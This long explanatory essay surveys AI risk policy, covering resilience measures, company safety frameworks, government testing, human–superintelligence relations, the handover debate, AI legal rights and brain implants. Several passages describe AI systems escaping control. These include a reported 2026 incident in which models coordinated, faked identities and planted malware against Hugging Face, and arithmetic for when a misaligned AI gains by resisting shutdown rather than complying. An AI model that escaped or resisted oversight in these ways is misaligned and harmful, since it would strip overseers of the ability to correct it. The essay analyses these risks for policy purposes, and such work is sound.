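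The best precedent for those who favor preparation is computer security. When the first worms spread across the internet, teenagers could shut down major websites. Software makers responded by releasing fixes faster, paying people to report flaws and testing their programs automatically, and governments didn't restrict access to the internet. For years, some of the testing tools have been far better than any person at finding flaws, and anyone can download them. They have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they are testing.

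Kapoor and Narayanan concede that this transition was painful, that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended, and that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The precedent is weaker in biology, because nobody can fix a vulnerability in the human body overnight. They answer that releasing a pathogen takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. That is sensible for now, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a technology explosion to reduce the expertise and resources an attacker needs, which would leave fewer points at which to intervene.

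### A superintelligent adversary

Measures against misuse, such as offline hospital records, are designed for a human attacker with limited skill. The case that superintelligence would be fatal by default concerns a misaligned AI system. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that by the time anyone noticed the misalignment, the AI might have copied itself and compromised the systems meant to shut it down, and offline records would not help much against that.

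The arithmetic of the hospital example also fails against a superintelligence. It assumes each measure reduces what the others let through, which is reasonable if the attackers are ordinary gangs that move on to an easier target. A superintelligence could study all the defences together and look for a way round every one. Some of those defences might be AI systems, perhaps copies of the attacker. Bernardi and colleagues also apply their method to the loss of control, and their remedies include having government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles. The agencies can do this only while they have more power than those systems.

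So resilience cannot replace alignment or a decision not to build the system, but it may reduce the danger from a misaligned system that is not yet overwhelmingly capable. In the earlier shutdown example, the system would do better by resisting than by complying only if its chance of success was above 12.5%. Defences that cut this chance from 20% to 10% would give it a reason to comply, and would give people more time to discover its real goals. If its chance was 99%, the system would still do better by resisting even after defences halved that chance. The value of resilience therefore depends on how long AI remains dangerous but beatable, which depends, again, on the speed of takeoff.

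### What helps whoever is right

Society can start preparing without settling these disagreements, because some measures are useful whichever view is right. The table roughly sorts several of these measures by how much they would help in three situations.

| Measure | Change is slow and misuse is the main danger | Change is fast and alignment works | Change is fast and alignment fails |
|---|---|---|---|
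| Securing hospitals, power grids and small agencies | Helps | Helps | Helps against weaker systems |
| Screening DNA orders, cleaning indoor air and stockpiling masks | Helps | Helps | Makes one route of attack harder |
| Reporting incidents and letting outsiders audit companies | Helps | Helps | Helps if weaker systems fail first |
| Bringing the best AI into government quickly | Helps | Helps a great deal | Could give a hostile system access |
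| Agreeing in advance to share power and resources in space | Little use yet | Helps a great deal | No use |
| Letting anyone download the strongest models | Helps defenders and attackers | Spreads dangerous weapons | Makes the system impossible to recall |
| Halting work on superintelligence worldwide | Delays benefits | Delays benefits but gives institutions time | Probably helps most |

The first three measures already have support from people who otherwise disagree. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend stocks of protective equipment and ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in indoor air. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* sets out plans to fund protective equipment, air cleaning and medical countermeasures, and to secure organisations that can't afford to defend their computers. Kapoor and Narayanan say that both sides in the debate over how abnormal AI is want transparency,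 audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Cleaner air would also reduce ordinary infections, so a government could justify it even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon.

The disputed measures mostly speed AI up, spread it or hold it back. Bringing AI into government is one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's main recommendations, but it would be among the worst things to do if the AI were secretly misaligned. A government could reduce this conflict by first using AI for advice that officials can check, and by making sure it can still function with the system switched off.

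Adopting only the measures everyone agrees on would be a mistake, because they deal mainly with misuse and accidents. A country could complete all of them and be hardly safer from a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

### How ready the companies are

The leading companies have written safety frameworks, which describe what capabilities would make a model dangerous and how the company would respond. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two thresholds. OpenAI will not deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and for a model with a "Critical" capability it also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders may reject them. A board committee oversees the leaders.

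The summer of 2026 tested these arrangements. The OpenAI models whose escape came to light in July had attacked Hugging Face, a site on which much open-source AI work depends. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the models coordinated for months, faked identities and planted malware before anyone caught them. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company then stopped training for two weeks and announced new security measures. It also slowed down its next model, Astra, because of the model's cyber abilities. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that Astra had neared the critical threshold, while Forlini reports that it had reached it.

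This record is mixed. OpenAI held back an important product as it neared a threshold, and its new monitoring requires about 20% more computing, which is a lot for a company to spend for show. But OpenAI took months to notice an escape, so it is not prepared for a more capable system that tries to hide. It also began rewriting the framework just as a model approached one of the framework's limits. It had learned enough that summer to justify a revision, and outsiders can judge whether the new rules are weaker by comparing the old and new thresholds.

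There is also a dispute about who applies the rules. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this on 18 August, saying that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Next Web points out that both accounts describe the same arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams each handle one kind of risk. The team's former head, Dylan Scandinaro, had been in the job for about five months and now works on the implications of self-improving AI.

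Splitting up risk assessment could be an improvement, since assessors who work next to the engineers may find problems sooner. It could also leave nobody to notice when two moderate risks combine into a serious one, or to oppose a release that several teams want. An organisation chart isn't enough to judge whether the split is an improvement. It would help more to know who has the authority to stop a training run, and whether that person has ever used it against the wishes of the company's leaders.

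OpenAI has since adopted a stricter ideal. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, the documents would amount to "safety cases", the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls these "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI will be hard. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This claim is easier to test, since an auditor could check it in an afternoon, but a halt order helps only after somebody has noticed a problem.

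### The industry's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best source for comparing companies. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+ and Mistral last with an F. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C between the winter and summer editions. The companies did worst on existential safety, where the institute's summary gives Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F.

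The grades partly measure openness, because the reviewers relied mainly on what companies had published. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that four of the nine, including all three that failed overall, did not answer the institute's survey. A company might have better safeguards than it discloses, but people outside it could not check them and would have little basis for trusting them.

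According to the reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger line, in some cases by making the promise depend on what competitors do. The reviewers also found that several frameworks lacked measurable thresholds or independent audits, and that it was unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without executives' agreement.

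OpenAI's pauses in August and September, which came after the reviewers had finished, show that a company can still stop on its own. But both pauses followed a failure, while the abandoned promises were to stop before one. Stopping beforehand would matter far more with a system where people might not get a second attempt.

### What governments can check

Companies have commercial reasons to judge their own models favourably, so readiness also depends on whether governments can test those models. Bernardi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Britain's AI Safety Institute had not gained access to leading models before their release, partly because coordinating with similar institutes in other countries was hard. Companies were therefore releasing their most advanced models before any public body had tested them.

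Regulators can already hold AI companies to some rules. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. However, a regulator that only reads a company's documents still depends on the company to find the danger. After the attack on Hugging Face, members of Congress wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic demanding answers, and a British regulator said it was monitoring the problem. They knew about the attack because OpenAI had chosen to describe it at a security conference. Hugging Face's chief executive wanted the law to require such disclosures, which would be one of the cheapest measures in the table above.

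Kapoor and Narayanan think the American government is badly placed to build more resilience. It would have to pass laws, allocate money, coordinate agencies and warn hospitals and small businesses quickly, and they argue that decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures have made it bad at all of these. They had seen no concrete federal action even on the transparency and auditing that both sides support. This is a problem for their own programme, because a government that cannot manage ordinary policy will not build resilience either. It may then fall back on emergency restrictions, which need only a decision by the president.

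In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement under which the American government could examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. An October analysis in Lawfare argued that the government's other actions had turned this into a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the arrangement, so outsiders could not tell what officials tested or how well. Thirty days is also short, given that METR's staff needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to study one question about the pace of the company's research. And because the period ends with a release, officials get no time with a model that a company keeps for its own use.

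## Living alongside superintelligent systems

Officials need to know how much a model is supposed to decide before they can test it properly. A system that drafts tax laws for ministers to read needs different safeguards from one that sets the taxes itself. Even if developers solve alignment, society still has to settle how much a system should decide, because one that does exactly what its makers intended may leave everyone else with very little say.

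### Five possible relations

The table sorts the possibilities by who has final authority, meaning who decides when people and the system disagree.

| Relation | Who has final authority | What would keep it stable | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The user | It acts only when someone uses it | Users give it more independence because supervision is slow |
| Obedient agent | Its owner or a government | Training, an off switch, and other systems that monitor it | It disobeys, or it obeys a dictator |
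| Partner | Neither side alone; contracts and courts settle disputes | Each side has something the other wants | People run out of things to offer |
| Guardian | The system | It cares about people and goes on caring | Its care is mistaken or fades, and nobody can dismiss it |
| Successor | The system, with people gone or irrelevant | Its own power | It pursues nothing worth having, and may not even be conscious |

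A hospital could use a system in any of the first four ways. As a tool, it would list treatments and a doctor would choose among them. As an obedient agent, it would run the wards on the hospital's orders. As a partner, it would run them under a contract and could refuse work. As a guardian, it would decide what was good for the patients, and nobody could overrule it.

Tools are easy to control because their limits leave part of the work to people. One tool may be brilliant but narrow, while another is broad but needs supervision. But customers pay more for systems that need less supervision, which pushes developers to turn tools into agents.

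In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre distinguishes loyalty to a particular person or organisation from service to humanity broadly. He also distinguishes behaving well from caring, since an employee can follow every order without being committed to the employer. Good behaviour may be enough from an agent whose owner can inspect and replace it, but an agent acting as a guardian would have to care, because nobody could correct it later if it had only been behaving well.

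### Gods and slaves

Suleyman wants superintelligence to stay under human control. *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes the aim as a system that is "contained, value-aligned, and always focused on human well-being". He told Bloomberg (2025) that the industry uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that outperforms all humans combined at every task, and that it was very uncertain how to contain and align one.

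Harari doubts that people could make superintelligent systems serve them for long. His remark about creating gods and keeping them as slaves comes from a conversation with Suleyman, *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), published on 18 November in The Humanist Review, a Microsoft magazine. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) reports that he had argued at Davos in January that AI is an agent that can learn, decide and create independently, not merely a tool. If so, it may not keep obeying people.

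People often control others who know far more than they do. Shareholders dismiss chief executives, and voters remove finance ministers whose economics they do not understand. This works because a replacement of similar ability is available, rival experts can expose bad work, and the expert usually needs the job.

These protections are weaker with a superintelligence. The replacement might be a copy with the same flaw, and the system might not need anything its owners could withhold. Outside scrutiny would also be harder, since nobody can check a twenty-year economic plan the way they would check a proof.

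The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to use aligned AI systems to monitor the others and to stay ahead of any that are misaligned, according to *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Barak thinks the present path will not achieve this. Mowshowitz adds that the plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set.

Whether Harari is right depends on how much more capable than humans these systems become. People could plausibly stay in charge of systems somewhat more able than the best experts, especially if they could compare several independent ones. But Suleyman's promise of containment would also have to hold for a system that outperforms all humans combined, and he acknowledges that nobody is sure how to contain one.

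Diamandis replies that an aligned system would support people anyway. This shows only that people might be well looked after if they were no longer in charge, which doesn't answer Harari's question.

### The mother and the infant

Diamandis took his main example from Hinton, who told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that he knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother. Hinton wanted developers to build something like maternal instincts into AI.

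A baby controls its mother only in a narrow sense. Its crying gets her out of bed at night, but it doesn't decide where the family lives or whether it gets an injection. The mother has final authority, so the comparison describes a guardian, and anyone who uses it concedes Harari's point about control.

Mothers' care for their infants shows that a capable being can care reliably about a helpless one. Evolution produced that care over a great many generations because mothers who ignored their infants left fewer descendants. But AI developers select mostly for behaviour that people rate highly, which a system could produce without caring about anyone.

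Relatives, doctors and courts can also step in when a mother fails her child, and they are about as capable as she is. Her failure usually harms one family. If one mother in a thousand badly neglected her child, the other 999 children would escape that harm. If a single system looked after everyone and had the same chance of failing, the average harm would be the same, but the failure would be an existential catastrophe.

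People under an AI guardian would remain dependent on it, as would their descendants, whereas a good mother raises her children to manage without her. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports Musk's view that people will become "like pet Labradors", which describes that arrangement better than a comparison to mother and child. Musk also backs technology that connects brains to computers so that people can keep an advantage.

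A superintelligent guardian of humanity would be responsible for billions of people who want different things. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, argues that not even one person has a single coherent will, let alone a whole species, so any permanent settlement creates permanent losers who are right to reject it. This argument counts against any authority that nobody can remove, whether it is an AI or a king. Elected governments also rule over people who disagree with them, but the losers of an election can try again.

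### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose final authority without meaning to give it up. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) recounts that Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" for this in 2025, contrasting it with a sudden loss of control. They argue that institutions serve people partly because citizens vote and customers choose what to buy, but also because governments and companies need people to work, pay taxes and fight. AI could remove that need even if people could still vote.

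Imagine a democracy whose largest AI company pays half of all the taxes that AI companies pay. The figures are invented.

| | At the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from people's work and spending | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Revenue from AI companies | 10% | 50% | 85% |
| Police, soldiers and officials who are human | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| Revenue lost if half of all workers strike for a month | 3.3% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
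| Revenue lost if the largest AI company leaves | 5% | 25% | 43% |

The process begins when companies replace workers because AI is cheaper. An employer may want to keep its staff, but it will lose customers to competitors that replace theirs. As wages fall, the government taxes AI companies instead of wages, which looks like a sensible way to pay for pensions.

The government's incentives then change. When it relied on income tax, it gained from keeping citizens healthy and educated, because they earned more. After 20 years it collects nearly the same revenue whether they are well or ill. A month-long strike by half the workforce costs it almost nothing, but the largest AI company can threaten to take away 43% of its revenue, so ministers have good reason to see that company's lobbyists first.

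The military and culture both come to depend less on people. As the government automates its army, it has less reason to fear a mutiny. AI systems write much of the news and entertainment, and companies spend some of their growing profits persuading the public that further automation is good. Public support leads to friendlier laws, which raise those profits further.

Elections still take place, but the winners depend on the companies. Voters could have stopped the process at any point, but it kept making goods cheaper. If a later government ignores an election result, citizens have little left to withhold in protest.

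*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a kind of loss of control that no single system or event causes. In the pathway it models, people lose their jobs and eventually cannot afford what they need to survive. This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Testing models one at a time would not reveal the danger, so much of the work of preventing it would fall to governments as they decide how society uses AI and how people get an income.

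The change would also be hard to notice. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux asks how people will know if they begin to lose their agency. One possible answer is for governments to publish figures like those in the table every year. It would also be useful to measure how often officials overrule an AI's recommendation and whether doing so changes the outcome. An official who approves 999 out of 1,000 recommendations after ten seconds on each has formal authority but isn't really making the decisions.

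### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Some critics doubt that a loss of relative power is bad. The Industrial Revolution weakened the aristocracy, yet individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse, and hardly anyone now regrets the change. But aristocrats lost power to other people, who had similar needs and whose ranks they could join. Their fates also varied widely by country. Many British families kept their estates, whereas Russian families lost theirs in the Russian Revolution.

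Countries that depend on oil revenue are a closer comparison, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing citizens much. Many of them are dictatorships, which fits the theory. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can survive a change in who pays for them. Norway still needs its citizens to work and defend the country, however, so it tests only part of the argument.

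Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, disputes the predicted speed. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his argument that people who expect machines to displace humans would have predicted, five or ten years ago, much higher unemployment from systems as capable as today's. This is fair evidence that institutions adapt slowly, but weaker evidence about what happens once companies need no human staff. Ball concedes that "many foundational tenets of liberalism" might have to go if autonomous companies begin to beat human ones.

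*Why do we need social singularity?* points out that these scenarios all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is open to question, because people who have lost their wages cannot buy much, and angry voters may block new data centres. A backlash could stop the process, but it would have to come early, while people's votes still count.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether civilisation was still organised around human flourishing before AI arrived. If it was not, the decline may have begun long ago. That would not refute the proposed mechanism of disempowerment, but it would make protecting today's institutions a less adequate remedy.

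### The argument over handover

In a handover, people would deliberately give AI systems lasting final authority, turning them from agents or partners into guardians. By November 2026, the leading AI companies were publicly arguing about handover.

Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule everyone. He did not prefer this outcome, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and he feared extinction more. Alexander is more willing to accept AI rule. Teslo quotes his suggestion that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, they should ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". This suggestion depends largely on establishing that a system is fully aligned, which is the hardest problem in the field, and Teslo doubts that it can be done.

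Society could hand over control to superintelligent systems to varying degrees. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists five versions of this handover, with names running from "Kemalist AI" to "God". One is "Night Watchman", political philosophers' term for a state that does little more than protect people from violence and theft. A system with only that job could leave most other decisions to people.

A few people go further and welcome a successor to humanity. According to Teslo, Musk has described the spread of superintelligence to the stars as a success for a "biological bootloader", a reference to the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed.

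Nobody has a reliable count of how many people support handover. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate of 30% to 40% of the AI safety community, but Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before her essay appeared. Ball calls the expectation of handover a "silent consensus" and says people share it because they think handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good. A count of supporters should therefore exclude employees who expect handover but dread it.

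On 25 November Mills reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024 Amodei imagined AI systems leading research and giving orders to humans, and an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. But he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

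Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Anthropic CEO怒斥让AI接管人类意志说法荒谬，并讽刺同行全在演戏* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that he distinguished surrendering human will from automating particular tasks, such as driving, designing cancer drugs and writing software. He suggested drawing the line at AI that improves itself without meaningful human oversight. He also accused his rivals of posturing, since their products automate just as much as Anthropic's.

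The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) points out that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Williams doesn't believe the denial. He thinks readers can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz checked the denial against Amodei's public statements and found it consistent with them. The closest he found to a contradiction was a 2023 company slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box", which he doubts Amodei wrote.

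Most of Amodei's remarks are compatible with his denial if people can take back the decisions they give to AI. A city that lets AI drive its buses can go back to human drivers, and a university can remove an AI that runs a laboratory. An AI that decides everyone's income is much closer to handover, because the people who might want to overrule it would depend on it for their living.

Keeping the right to take a decision back from AI is not enough if using that right would do too much damage. A company that withdrew AI from its research would soon fall behind, and after 20 years of relying on AI, few people might remember how to do the work. Mowshowitz argues that not building superintelligence is the only plan he knows that avoids handover without being at least as bad. He thinks most companies know that handover is unwanted but have nothing better to offer. If he is right, Amodei could be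 sincere and still lead his company towards handover.

Outsiders can judge what companies do more easily than what their leaders believe. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) defines "AI Handoff" as a process in which humans hand over significant decision-making power, so the term covers small steps as well as a single large decision. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo wants companies to tell the government how much of their work they have automated. Teslo raises the question of when most of humanity would be asked to consent, which such reports could not resolve.

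### Identifying agents and paying for what they do

Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, expects governments to make much of their AI policy amid a series of urgent security problems. Some of the rules needed for coexistence are routine enough to settle beforehand, and rules on identification are probably the easiest.

People need to know when they are dealing with an AI agent and who is responsible for it. At present, AI is better at identifying people than the reverse. Zhou found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could often name him as the author of unpublished essays, and sometimes needed only ten or twelve messages from a conversation. But an agent that writes to a bank may give no sign of who sent it.

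A workable system for identifying AI agents might resemble vehicle registration. Each agent would carry a code that identified its developer and the person or company using it, and banks and government websites would refuse agents without one. Ordinary users could keep their names private unless a court asked for them. Criminals would run unregistered agents, just as some drive with false number plates, so the codes would mainly help honest organisations identify agents to refuse.

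Once investigators have traced an agent, someone has to pay for the harm it did. The Harvard Crimson mentions two incidents that need different rules. In October 2026 a hacker used AI agents to breach more than a hundred company websites, and ordinary criminal law can deal with the hacker. In the July attack on Hugging Face, the agents belonged to OpenAI, and nobody had told them to attack. A victim might never be able to prove that a particular engineer was careless. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm whether or not anyone was careless, which gives it a reason to prevent attacks that outsiders cannot foresee.

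Liability deters companies too little when the harm they could cause exceeds what they can pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $10 billion. It therefore has too little reason to spend $50 billion on removing the danger, although society would gain. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but no insurer could pay for an existential catastrophe, so governments need rules for such risks that apply before the harm occurs.

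### Income and a political voice

If AI does most of the work, people will need another source of income, and the usual proposals are cash payments or shares in the companies that own the AI. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. Alaskans could still vote and earn wages, but people with no wages would depend much more on whoever set the payment.

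An income therefore needs protection that a single government cannot easily remove. A constitution could guarantee citizens a minimum share of national income, or citizens could own company shares with voting rights. Ownership has the advantage of giving people something companies need. But a government with an automated army could still take the shares, so it also matters that humans hold enough positions in the police, the army and the courts to refuse an illegal order.

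Ordinary people also need a voice in writing these rules. *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You* describes OpenAI's thirteen-page paper on industrial policy as an attempt to write the political theory of the next decade of AI. The company may have good ideas, but it would be one of the main payers under any such arrangement. In *Harari ve Suleyman'ın Yapay Zekâ Beklentisi*, Kalaycı (2026) attacks the Suleyman–Harari conversation from the left and places both men in the same ideological camp as monopoly capital. Whether or not that is right, a historian and an executive cannot speak for people whose jobs are at stake.

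### Legal rights for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose protecting people by giving limited legal rights to AI systems whose goals differ from ours. People have reason to switch such a system off, so it has reason to strike first, and that gives people more reason to switch it off quickly. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. They would let these systems make contracts, own property and sue, so that both sides had more to gain from continued trade than from conflict.

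Suppose that a system would get 100 units of whatever it wants if it took over, and nothing if it tried and failed. Without rights, it expects only 20 units from cooperating, because its makers may retrain it or take what it produces. It would then do better by attempting a takeover if its chance of success were above 20%. If rights let it earn and keep 60 units by cooperating, that chance would have to be above 60%. Giving the system these rights doesn't require it to be conscious, just as a company can own property without having feelings.

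Like resilience, rights help only while people have enough power to make conflict risky. Rights might also shorten that period, because systems that own property could outbid people for land and energy and pay for lobbying, which would speed up gradual disempowerment. Taxes and limits on what AI systems may own would reduce this danger, but also reduce what a system gains by cooperating. The bargain also depends on trust, and a system has little reason to trust developers who can rewrite its goals.

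Others would protect AI systems for their own sake. Business Standard reported in October 2026 that Anthropic would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models from 12 November. The ban covers only extreme cases and exempts dark fiction and research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, that is, whether their interests matter in themselves. Suleyman argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in December that he had called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

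Suleyman makes two separate claims, one about whether models can suffer and one about whether teaching them to value their own welfare makes them harder to control. The teaching might make models resist shutdown even if they can suffer, and it might do no harm even if they cannot. Researchers could test the claim about control by training two copies of a model, teaching only one that its welfare matters, and comparing how often each tries to avoid being switched off. No one has a comparable test for suffering. A model's statements about its feelings are weak evidence, because it learned to talk about feelings from human writing.

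While it is uncertain whether AI systems are conscious, it is better to judge a protection by its burdens and risks for people than by confidence that the systems are conscious. A ban on pointless cruelty barely restricts users and doesn't require developers to teach a model anything about its own importance. A right to refuse shutdown could take away people's main defence against a misaligned system. Giving systems the vote would be riskier still, since one could copy itself a million times before an election and gain a million votes.

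## Systems joined to the human brain

Some technologists hope that people will join with superintelligent systems rather than have to live alongside them. Silicon Valley calls this "the Merge", Vance writes in *The Merge*, a magazine profile of the first person to receive a brain implant from Neuralink. Musk founded Neuralink in 2016, partly so that people could keep up with AI. Kurzweil, who told Time's readers in 2014 not to fear AI, predicts in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) that microscopic robots will link people's brains to computers in the 2030s. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that a merger was probably humanity's best hope, because two species will come into conflict if both want something that only one can have.

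If people merged with superintelligent systems, there would be no rival to fear. This argument holds only if engineers can link brains to AI before separate AI systems get far ahead, if people still make the decisions once they are connected, and if they remain the same people afterward.

### How the devices read and stimulate the brain

A brain–computer interface is a device that links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. Neurons send brief electrical pulses, which a nearby electrode can pick up. Neurons in the motor cortex, which controls movement, fire in one pattern when someone tries to say "b" and in another when they try to say "s", even if paralysis stops the message from reaching the mouth.

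*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the speech area of the motor cortex of a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control movement. The system decodes his attempts to speak, not his opinions or memories. As he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting. A language model then finds the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000, and a synthetic version of his old voice can read the sentence aloud.

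Other designs keep the electrodes out of the brain tissue, but their signal is less detailed. Some electrodes lie on the brain's surface. The company Synchron mounts 16 electrodes on a stent, a small mesh tube, which doctors guide through the blood vessels to a large vein beside the motor cortex. *Brain-computer interface*, an update for clinicians, explains that this avoids the risks of opening the skull. Ultrasound can detect changes in blood flow that accompany brain activity, but these changes take seconds, while neurons fire in milliseconds.

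A device can send information to the brain by passing small currents through electrodes, which make nearby neurons fire. Cochlear implants have long done this with the hearing nerve. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) describes five people who received artificial sensations of touch through electrodes in the brain over two to ten years. On 53 occasions a sensation continued after the stimulation stopped, usually for less than ten seconds, and none was painful. This is good news for people who want to feel what a robotic hand is holding. But nobody knows how to put even a paragraph of text into someone's mind this way, and merging a human mind with an AI would require sending far more than that.

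### What implants could do by late 2026

Very few people have had these implants. Xing and colleagues cite a review that found 67 participants in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023. Neuralink had worked with more than 30 by November 2026, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to begin a trial called LINK. The company calls this the first American "pivotal" trial of an implanted brain–computer interface, meant to provide the main evidence for approval. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the FDA has approved the trial, not the implant. The company did not announce the trial's size or length.

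The best-documented results are in speech. The man in Card and colleagues' study used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, produced almost two million words and kept a full-time job. When he copied sentences from a screen, the software got more than 99% of the words right. Everyday conversation was harder, and he judged 53% of his sentences exactly right at the first attempt and 92% at least mostly right after he corrected some of them.

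In October 2026 Neuralink announced that a participant in its speech study, VOICE, had reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with 5.8% of the words wrong. If errors fell at random, about 45% of ten-word sentences would contain at least one. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) points out that the figures come from one person and that the company did not describe the task. Neuralink plans to recruit about six people for the study.

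The table compares these results with figures from *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a review that covers two earlier speech implants and healthy people. The figure for imagined finger movements comes from Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

| How the person communicates | Words a minute |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation, healthy speaker | 160 |
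| Speech implant, vocabulary of 1,024 words | 78 |
| Neuralink speech implant, one participant's first week | 75 |
| Speech implant, vocabulary of 125,000 words | 62 |
| Card and colleagues' speech implant, everyday use at home | 56 |
| Neuralink implant, typing with imagined finger movements | 40 |
| Typing on a smartphone, healthy user | 36 |

In September 2026 Paradromics, one of Neuralink's several rivals, announced that the first recipient of its implant, a Michigan woman with motor neurone disease, had talked to her grandchildren on the phone in words she chose herself. Paradromics' *Think Fast* also advertises a rate of more than 200 bits a second. That is the device's score on a benchmark the company designed, and nobody has shown a person communicating anywhere near that fast.

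Others want to avoid implanted electrodes. Bridge Neurotech has raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound (Constantin, 2026, *‘The pieces are finally in place’*). Kurzweil has become an adviser to Subsense, whose system would have users inhale nanoparticles (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). The best-funded newcomer is Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded and which announced about $250 million of investment in January 2026, some of it from OpenAI. It plans to use molecules and ultrasound in place of electrodes, and it says it wants to bring biological and artificial intelligence together. When it launched, these were still research plans. If one of these methods works, it could matter more to merging humans with AI than a faster implant would, because few healthy people will agree to brain surgery for a better way to control a computer.

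The safety record is encouraging but short. The BrainGate trials, which used electrodes wired through the skin, followed 14 people for a combined 12,203 days. Xing and colleagues report 68 harmful events related to the device, or about two for each year a person had the implant. Half were skin irritation around the wound or connector, and six were serious. No participant had an infection inside the skull that required removing the device. Synchron's trial followed four people for a year and found no blocked veins and only mild side effects.

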